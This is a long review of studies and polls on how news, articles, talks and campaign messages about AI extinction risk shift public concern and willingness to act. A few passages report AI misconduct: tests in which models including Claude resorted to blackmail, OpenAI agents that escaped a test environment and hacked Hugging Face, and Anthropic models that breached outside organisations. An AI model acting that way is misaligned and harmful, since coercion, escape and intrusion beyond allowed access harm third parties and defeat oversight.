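Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, responded to the article by saying that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from competition between the groups that lobby governments, but thought the evidence had gone against the distraction argument there too. In his view, campaigners on AI safety and campaigners on AI ethics had repeatedly benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

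The LessWrong post that quotes him goes further, claiming that the extinction headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms. Only the February result supports this after correction. The post also reports the opposite complaint, that arguments about AI ethics have made "safety" an unwelcome word among American officials and so weakened the case for acting on existential risk.

One reader of the post suggested that the finding may hold for people with a passing interest in AI but not for committed members of either camp, who often dismiss the other. Another pointed out that news about immediate harms might still lower concern about extinction, because the result covers only the opposite effect. Hoes and Gilardi's data could be used to check this, since a quarter of the conditions used headlines about immediate harms, but their article gives no estimate of that effect.

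Critics still make the institutional argument. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to future threats to make present ones look small. He notes that a US government document of 2016 and a European Commission document of 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the statement on extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act a few months later.

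This order of events fits the distraction hypothesis, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction caused the weaker rules, since companies lobby against regulation whether or not anyone is talking about extinction. Narayanan's example is also limited, because we can't infer much about funding or legislation in general from one executive order that served both camps. Better evidence would come from tracking how much money, parliamentary time and news coverage each kind of risk received before and after May 2023. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, counts Hoes and Gilardi's finding against a simple distraction effect in individuals but likewise leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

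No other team appears to have published a direct replication. A related preprint, *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media*, concerns platforms where AI agents talk only to each other. Its main finding was that learning about such platforms made AI seem more of an existential threat. This agrees with the first half of Hoes and Gilardi's result. The effect was stronger among heavy users of AI, which does not fit well with the idea that familiarity reassures people.

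### The petitions

Hoes and Gilardi also came close to measuring action. Their 19 outcomes include support for a petition for responsible AI development and, as a separate item, signing a petition. Unlike support, which is an attitude, a signature would be observed behaviour if the researchers recorded a real one. However, signing takes very little effort, and a demand effect could inflate the number of signatures.

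The article reports no results for either petition outcome, and the June study, the largest of the three, did not include them. The published findings therefore do not show whether a rise of 7% of the scale in belief that AI could cause a catastrophe led any more people to sign. Hoes and Gilardi have posted their data and code in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers can check.

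## Longer articles, videos and talks about extinction risk

Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by at most 7% of the scale. Long articles and talks seem likely to have a larger effect, because they can explain how the danger might come about and answer objections, while a headline only asserts it. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by randomly assigning some people to a headline and others to the full argument behind it, so the comparison rests on separate studies, in which different people answered different questions. All of these studies measured attitudes or stated intentions, and none recorded behaviour.

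### Seventeen articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of threats to humanity, ran the earliest of these studies in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. It recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, 50 for each of ten surveys. Participants answered questions about extinction, read or watched one item about AI, and answered the questions again. The study had no control group.

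Otto's *Paper Summary* (2023), the organisation's own account of the study, lists the ten items, including a 500-word explainer from Vox, two articles from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's warnings and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie.

Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory also asked them to list events that could cause extinction, and counted the 40% who added AI to the list or moved it up as more aware. That figure is hard to interpret because the Observatory counted people who moved AI down the list as unaffected. Some people will rearrange such a list whatever they read in between, and under this rule their random changes can only raise the figure.

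The share who became more aware ranged from 26% to 64% across the ten items. If every item had worked equally well, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 21 points between the highest and lowest in groups of 50. Chance therefore probably explains much of the 38-point gap, but not all of it. The CNN segment did well, and Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Otto's post, credited Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another commenter, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that most of the clip is an interview with the film-maker James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well. He thought the clip did well because Barrat is a good speaker.

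The Observatory reported that the effect of videos was 4.8 percentage points larger than that of articles. But there were only three videos, all in English, while three of the seven articles were in Dutch, so the comparison can't separate the effect of format from that of language, and probably not from that of country either.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven new items and 350 Americans. This time it also asked them to rate their concern about extinction from AI from 0 to 10. Average concern rose after every item. The smallest rise was 0.7 points, for a Fox News video, and the largest was 1.5 points, for items from *The Economist* and CNN. These rises are 7% to 15% of the scale, which looks larger than the effect of the headlines, but the comparison is loose because Hoes and Gilardi asked about capability instead of concern and had a control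 group.

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants who had just seen an item from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time* expressed some trust in that outlet, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. But the Observatory's own results support other explanations at least as well. One *Time* article, in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for shutting AI development down, raised the average probability estimate by 11 points. Another *Time* article raised it by only about 4, and trust in the magazine can't explain that difference. The Fox News video raised it by about 8 points, as much as *The Economist* did. The video's title, "White House responds to concerns about AI development", suggests that it contained less of an argument that AI could cause extinction than the other items.

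If full arguments work better than headlines, longer items should work better than shorter ones. Across both rounds, longer articles tended to make more people aware, and the trend was weaker for videos. Two articles of similar length, from Salon and *The Washington Post*, had very different effects, so length explains at most part of an article's effect.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports the same participants' views on a six-month pause in training systems more capable than GPT-4. The share who said that AI laboratories should pause rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the laboratories did not rose from 22% to 35%. Participants' average stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause rose by 1.5 points out of 10 after the CNN item and Yudkowsky's article, but by only 0.1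 and 0.3 after the Fox News items. No such referendum has been called, so participants could say they would vote without having to act on it.

### Adding a control group, and a placebo

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment Johanna ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to join a control group, which the Observatory lacked. All three articles explained how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the risks, another stressed promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

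The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. About 9% of its readers gave the risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely to give the lowest. Readers also found it less credible, which offset part of its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, apparently because it made regulation seem more likely to work, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look up the subject or talk about it in the next six months.

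Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so the differences in results could come from some other feature of the articles. Still, her study used random assignment, so it is better evidence than the Observatory's that a full article can raise perceived risk.

Shorter written arguments had much less effect in an informal poll of about 570 Americans. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that the 500 people in the main round raised their average estimate of the chance that advanced AI leads to extinction or severe loss of human power by about 1.3 points. About 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them.

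The pollsters also included a placebo, which they introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Some participants were evidently responding to the label or answering carelessly. In a study without a placebo, such answers would have looked like persuasion.

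The argument from expert opinion performed worst. One reader of the results suggested this was because it told people that experts put the risk at a figure such as 5%, while participants' own average estimate was 24%. Someone who has just answered 24% may find the experts' figure reassuring.

The wording of a question can greatly exaggerate a message's apparent effect. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 100 people read one of four short explainers for about three minutes on average. When he then asked how the reading had changed their concern, 79% said it had increased. AI Impacts instead asked its participants for an estimate twice, and 20% raised it. The two studies used different texts, but Wilson's participants may also have felt more pressure to please the researcher, because they had to judge the effect of his material and 20 of them were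 his friends and relatives.

### The Harvard book talk

At the Harvard event on 11 March 2026, Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares then talked for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections beforehand and asked, for example, whether chatbots might be easier to align than other kinds of AI, since they learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better.

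In AI Impacts' first poll, listing counterarguments below each argument apparently reversed the effect, with 21 people lowering their estimates and 7 raising them. At Harvard the average estimate rose despite the objections, possibly because Soares was there to answer them.

About 180 people attended. The first survey got 129 responses, or 72% of the audience, and the second got 113. Only 89 people, about half of the audience, answered both. The 40 who answered only the first might have left early, lost interest or disliked the talk. The mean rise among the 89 was 6.4 points. If the missing 40 did not change their minds at all, the mean rise among everyone who took the first survey was:

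6.4 × 89 ÷ 129 = 4.4 points

If they lowered their estimates by 10 points on average, the rise was only 1.3 points. Nothing suggests that they did, but the survey cannot rule it out.

The audience was also self-selected, having chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, its median estimate was about 50%, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that used a similar question without the condition that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of the audience, 93% already wanted the risk treated as a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who had not chosen to attend might have reacted quite differently to the same talk.

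Agreement that the risk should be a priority was already high and reached 96%, while the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. The share who were very or completely confident in their probability estimates rose from 17% to 28%, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, though a fluent speaker can also make an audience more confident than the arguments justify.

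The effect depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

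One other person had heard nothing before. The familiar groups' estimates may have stayed the same simply because these people had already heard the arguments. Starting near the top of the scale doesn't explain the difference, since all the groups began with similar estimates. The fall among experts comes from two people, and Kestin and Soares treat it as tentative.

One weakness is that the researchers asked about familiarity only in the second survey, after the talk. People who found the talk startling may have concluded that they knew little beforehand, while those it left unmoved may have felt that they had heard it all before. Such answers would create some of the pattern in the table even if familiarity made no difference.

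### Human-like wording and the Doomsday packet

Saying that a chatbot "thinks" and "decides" may make it seem more capable, or more threatening, than describing it as software. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested this between January and May 2026 on Americans with no background in computer science. The researchers recruited 900 people through Prolific and analysed responses from 815, excluding the others mainly because they got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

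Each participant received one of five packets at random, each with extracts from three articles. Two packets explained large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two explained the recommendation systems that choose what to show people on sites such as Netflix. For each topic, one packet described the technology in human-like terms and the other used neutral language. For example, one packet stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Both versions contained the same information, so the experiment tests the effect of emphasis more cleanly than most framing studies do.

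The wording made almost no difference. The researchers compared 13 outcomes, including loss of human control, job replacement and trust in safety testing. They used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent because they compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The study does not rule out very small effects, or larger ones from years of exposure to such language.

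The researchers gave the fifth packet, called Doomsday, to 100 people and analysed the responses of 97. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on tests in which AI models, including its own Claude, resorted to blackmail. The researchers included this packet to check that a single session could change anybody's views.

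Reading the packet changed some of the participants' views. They came to see AI's effect on society as less positive (Bayes factor about 147,000 to 1) and became less confident that testing can make AI safe (about 37 to 1). The evidence favoured no change in their views on whether AI would replace human work, or on how far users and developers are responsible for harm. The result was inconclusive for loss of control, perhaps the packet's most obvious subject. The sample of 97 may have been too small to detect a modest change.

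The researchers assigned the packet at random, but they compared Doomsday readers' answers before and after reading, as the Observatory had done, instead of using the other groups as a control. The questions on safety testing also differed between the two surveys, and everyone received them in the same order, so the fall in confidence could come partly from harder questions in the second survey. The result on AI's effect on society is more secure because the researchers asked the same question both times. Since all five groups answered the same surveys, comparing Doomsday readers with readers of the neutral packets would deal with both problems.

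The Doomsday result and the tiny effect of wording together suggest that readers respond more to what a text claims about AI than to whether it describes AI in human terms.

### Who changes their mind

Most participants in these studies were new to the subject in some way. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reports that only about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch participants in the Existential Risk Observatory's first round named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any of the material. The Observatory wrote on the forum LessWrong that people typically named climate change, an asteroid strike or a pandemic. The packet readers had no technical training, although 89% had used a chatbot.

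Only the Harvard survey compared newcomers with people who already knew the arguments. Its 16 newcomers showed a large average rise, which is consistent with the idea that a first encounter with the argument matters most. Because they had chosen to attend, the result is weak evidence about the general public, most of whom would not.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. At Harvard, by contrast, familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the talk. The difference may be partly because unworried people who know little about the subject seldom go to talks about it but do sometimes answer a researcher's email. Worried experts also have more reason to learn the concepts, so Field's finding doesn't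 show that learning them makes experts worry. Most of the AI safety researchers in his survey came from a fellowship in that field, and only about 10% of the people he emailed replied.

Politics may affect which arguments persuade people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people reacted to a script on AI risk as they heard it. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable persuasive effect.

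The groups had no control condition, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, including an admission that the risk sounds like Hollywood. Still, the result agrees with AI Impacts' poll that an appeal to authority was a poor way to raise concern.

### Demand effects and durability

Demand effects are possible in all three main studies. The Harvard poll's anonymity reduced the pressure to agree with Soares but did not remove it.

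The Doomsday results are a little harder to attribute to readers wanting to please the researchers. Readers trying to give the expected answers would presumably have agreed more strongly that humans could lose control of AI, but the evidence that they did was inconclusive. Such demand effects probably account for some of the change in these studies, but nobody has measured how much.

None of the three studies included a follow-up survey days or weeks later. The Observatory cited earlier research finding that about half of such effects persist, but it did not test this on its own participants. The Harvard and packet results describe opinions at the end of a single session.

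Films and online videos can reach far more people than any of these experiments, but there is even less evidence about their effects. The YouTube channel AI in Context judged its video about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, partly by its ratings, 97.3% of which were likes. The ratings came from people who had chosen to watch the video, and viewers can like a video without changing their minds.

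The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name three possible causes of extinction. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who mentioned AI or something similar rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The organisation calls this a rough measure and puts little weight on the exact figure. The surveys used new samples, so the rise does not show whether the people who read the Vox explainer or watched the CNN clip in 2022 still remember it.

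## Which harms move people to say they will act: a message test from 2025

Campaigners need people to sign petitions, write to politicians and vote, and worry alone may not get them to do so. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a November 2025 preprint, Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala, Jai Bhambra and Rowan Emslie asked which AI harms campaigners should talk about to get people to act. They concluded that messages about jobs and children have the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk the least. They based this on a survey in which people chose between messages, and did not record whether anyone acted.

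All four authors work for organisations with an interest in the answer. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand rules that reduce the risks of AI. Bhambra works for the campaign agency Blue State, and Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper names no funder. The four write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they hope public pressure over everyday harms will produce rules that also guard against catastrophe.

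### Eighteen messages, four at a time

The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They recruited respondents through five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

The test used three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The messages were similar in length, but some stated a risk, some appealed to what other people think, and some told a brief story. One of the mental health messages was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

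Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and asked for the best and the worst of the four. Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It prevents people from giving everything a high mark, as they often do on rating scales. The simplest way to score a message is:

(times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

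Each message appeared about 3,500 times in this survey, so a message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score +0.2. A score of zero means that people picked the message as best and as worst equally often.

Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed modestly. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst, and existential risk scored lowest of all. The written results give a theme score only for mental health, which averages zero if the therapist message is left out.

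The detailed results are less uniform than the paper's summary, which describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The theme came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. A sample of this size would contain only about 130 people of that age, so their result is uncertain.

### What the ranking measures

Trippenbach and colleagues write that they wanted to find the messages that would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But they also write that people chose the messages they found most and least "compelling". How compelling a message seems can differ a good deal from how likely it is to make people act. AI Impacts' placebo about music production, for example, struck people as compelling but did little to raise their estimates of the risk.

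MaxDiff scores are also purely relative. Every answer adds one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of the 18 messages balance out around zero and some theme has to come last. Extinction could rank last even if all 18 messages made people eager to act, and the same ranking could appear if none of them had any effect. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed a group that read no message and a question about how willing each person was to act.

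For the same reason, the result does not conflict with the experiments in which extinction messages raised concern. A message about extinction can increase a reader's worry and still affect her less than a message about her children would.

Testing only three wordings per theme is a bigger weakness than the number of respondents. With thousands of choices per message, the researchers could measure each sentence's appeal quite precisely, but three sentences are a small sample of what one could write about extinction. One badly received sentence lowered the overall result for the mental health theme. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier test in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports. Trippenbach and colleagues found instead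 that, for jobs and children, plain statements of risk did better than emotional storytelling. Neither result is likely to hold for every story.

People also rarely see four campaign messages at once. The strategist Anat Shenker-Osorio makes a similar criticism of most political message testing, including MaxDiff and randomised experiments, in Cross Tabs' *Say What You're For, with Anat Shenker-Osorio* (2025). Outside a survey, people first have to notice a message, and a frightening claim may get their attention even if it ranks last when they compare messages carefully.

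People who pick the winning theme, jobs, as the most compelling may respond by retraining rather than by acting politically. In the paper's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

### The two audiences come from a different survey

The paper also recommends two audiences, which it calls Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians. They come from a survey that Seismic ran in June 2025, four months before the message test, with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic's founder, Sander Volten, said in *On the Razor's Edge*, the foundation's press release about the survey, that AI was about to become a mainstream public concern. But respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment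 as a problem.

Seismic asked people to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements. Its analysts combined related answers into fewer dimensions, then used a statistical model to estimate each person's probability of belonging to each of 20 clusters. They assigned everyone to the most likely cluster. The clusters are a convenient way to describe the data, but their boundaries are not sharp because membership is probabilistic.

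Tech-Positive Urbanites, an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are keen users of AI but also worry about it, especially its effect on their own jobs. They protest more often than the average citizen. World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million people, are somewhat older and wealthier, and they sign petitions and vote. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs and worry more about society, with 57% concerned about AI decisions in warfare and 54% about AI decisions in politics.

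The claim that these groups are the easiest to mobilise is based on what they said about their worries and past habits, not on their response to the October messages. The paper's main advice is to use a message about keeping one's job, which may not suit World Guardians if they worry more about war and future generations than about their own work.

### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for the weak response to extinction messages. They took all three from research on other subjects and did not test them. They acknowledge that applying them to AI is an inference.

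According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend themselves by avoiding or rejecting the reminder and holding more firmly to their existing beliefs. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might therefore catch people's attention but then lead them to dismiss the warning.

The other themes don't fit this explanation very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about inequality and mental health, though the researchers suspect that worries about global security raised their score. Messages about children did well too, and focus group participants often brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Readers of the frightening article in Johanna's experiment also didn't simply dismiss the danger.

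The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. If someone puts one grain on the first square of a chessboard and doubles the number on each square after it, the last square alone needs about nine billion billion grains. People who can't picture this may also find it hard to believe that AI systems could improve very quickly by helping to build better ones. This seems to explain disbelief in a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* better than it explains a low score in a message test, since a reader can understand the claim that AI might kill everyone without thinking about growth.

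The third is the lack of a personal reference point. Most people know someone who has lost a job, whereas no one has experienced an AI takeover. This fits the success of messages about jobs and children, but it does not explain why weapons of mass destruction beat mental health. The research behind it is also mainly about memory. It shows that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which does not establish that they are more willing to act on it.

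Climate research offers some more direct evidence. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Those that stressed social relevance worked best at motivating people to share news articles. However, relevance to other people differs somewhat from relevance to oneself, and sharing an article is among the easiest ways to act on concern.

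### Later tests, in Britain and the United States

Extinction also ranked last in a randomised experiment from 2026. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 people, as one of its staff explains in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. On the Lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a technology entrepreneur.

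Two studies using different methods in different countries reached the same result about extinction, which is fairly strong evidence for it. They agree less about which message to use instead. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme, which performed best in the British experiment. A score of 14 on the index does not mean that 14% of people would act.

According to the forum post, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. This is observed behaviour, but the post gives only one figure for all participants, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than people who read about the environment. Social Change Lab itself warned, in its Manifund funding proposal for experiments of this kind, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail outside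 it.

Engagious judged messages about catastrophic risk more favourably after its American focus groups in July and August 2026. Its recommended script opens with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, as Trippenbach and colleagues would advise. It then recounts the Hugging Face attack, which had made the danger believable to the August participants. Next come future catastrophes, including AI that threatens humans by itself, and the script ends with proposals for regulation.

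Trippenbach and colleagues anticipated something like this in a footnote about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. They credit the film with changing public opinion and argue that it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If so, people can respond to a threat on that scale when they have a real event to compare it with. The Hugging Face attack may have given Engagious' participants one. It happened nine months after the October message test, so the ranking may already be out of date.

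Engagious' July groups also supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to convince people of the extinction risk to win their support for regulation.

### Should campaigners avoid the subject?

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, takes a blunt approach to what he calls a "massive awareness gap with the public". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI works with online creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, compared with just over 8,000 for everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026. Most of that difference presumably comes from the creator's existing audience, though the title evidently did not deter all viewers.

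Someone who believes that extinction is the largest risk has good reasons to say so. People who hear only about jobs will probably ask for policies on jobs, and retraining schemes do nothing to keep a powerful AI system under control. Campaigners who hide their main worry may also lose people's trust when it comes out. The average response to a message matters less to a protest movement than to a political party. One British adult in a thousand is more than 50,000 people, so a message that strongly moves a few people could build a large movement even if it has little effect on nearly everyone else.

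The forum post opposes leading with extinction in public messaging, but it credits ControlAI's team of three with using arguments about catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

The same post cites protests as evidence that extinction fails to mobilise the public. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, helped organise a London march in February 2026 that drew about 300 people, while a petition against a single data centre in Pennsylvania got over 1,800 signatures. But signing is much easier than marching, and the petitioners could hope to change a local decision. The march also wasn't purely about extinction. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, Pull the Plug, a group focused on existing harms, also helped organise it, and the two groups turned out in equal numbers.

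In reply to the worry about policy, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that outrage over chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, all of which might also help with more dangerous systems. They admit that the outrage could instead lead only to age limits. The forum post cites Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew out of concern about children and which the government later extended to AI chatbots. The post acknowledges that nobody has shown that the same route leads to controls on the most advanced AI.

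The two sides disagree less than the titles of their videos and papers suggest. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the writer Erik Hoel recommends the "panic, lobbying, and outrage" of climate activists, but the article also credits that movement with linking long-term risk to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises starting from common ground and speaking plainly.

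The tests support starting with a harm that people already recognise, at least when asking the general public to act, but they don't show that a message should leave out extinction. To test that, researchers would have to give some people a message about jobs alone and others the same message with a plain statement about extinction added, then count how many in each group took action.

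## The incidents and warnings of 2026 and what polls recorded

Most people in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face attack. By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Pollsters asked thousands of people that autumn about their attitudes, namely how concerned they were, what they believed about the risks and which policies they supported. Where pollsters had asked the same question about AI's dangers before the summer, the answers had mostly changed little, although several of the autumn results look dramatic.

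### What the public heard

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July 2026. Four days later OpenAI found that the attack had probably come from its own AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents had escaped from a controlled test, and neither company had noticed at first. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

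In September the news shifted from AI incidents to warnings about what AI might do. Early in the month a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore (2026) recounts in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the leading American companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

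President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage. At the end of September he announced that six companies had agreed to voluntary safety principles, with no stated consequences for ignoring them, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. By then AI had become an issue in November's congressional elections, partly because of noisy data centres that push up electricity bills.

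### From 17% to 73% on the same danger

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, recorded the highest figure for concern about extinction, at 73%. When asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% of respondents said they were very concerned and 35% said they were somewhat concerned.

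Three other polls covered the same danger between mid-September and mid-October. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Reuters/Ipsos questioned 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters. Ipsos also polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post, and The Pulse of NH carried ABC's report of the results as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

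| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 30 September–5 October, voters only | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Very concerned about a threat to human survival | 38% |
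| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | At least a significant risk that AI destroys humanity | 37% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

The three highest figures all include mild answers. Someone who had never thought about extinction until the interviewer raised it could reasonably say "somewhat concerned", especially when the wording is only that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. The figures for stronger answers are much closer together, at 33% to 38%, although three different organisations collected them. The polls suggest that a third of Americans or slightly more see extinction by AI as a serious danger and that roughly another third accept it as a possibility, though these estimates mix concern with judgements of likelihood.

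Commentators also often confuse belief in a risk with concern about it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, restates Quinnipiac's 73% as the share who believe the risk exists, though the question was about concern. Landymore's headline makes the opposite mistake by presenting Politico's results as concern. Politico's respondents rated the size of a risk, and those who called it moderate may have been calm about it.

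An open question, such as "What worries you most about AI?", would almost certainly produce a much lower figure for extinction, because people would have to think of it unprompted and choose it over every other worry. In March 2020, only 3% of Brewer and colleagues' respondents thought first of a takeover or the end of the world. The share would probably be higher today, but still far below 73%.

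Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, shows how one person can give both answers. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, he says his main concern is losing work to self-driving trucks, but he also brings up *The Terminator* and says he has no way to control where AI is going. He would probably be counted as worried about jobs if asked an open question, and might well have been among the 73% if asked Quinnipiac's.

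A question about survival shows how people feel once they have been reminded of the danger, while an open question shows what is already on their minds. Neither gives the true level of concern, but the open question is probably the better guide to behaviour, because people aren't given a reminder when they decide whether to open a chatbot or write to a politician.

Questions that list several harms fall in between. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 54% that it would increase economic inequality and 33% that it would cause human extinction. Hacking may have come first because of the summer's break-ins, though a single poll can't show that. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so by themselves. Human misuse was the greater worry for 52% and AI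 agents for 33%, even after months of stories about rogue agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried about human misuse.

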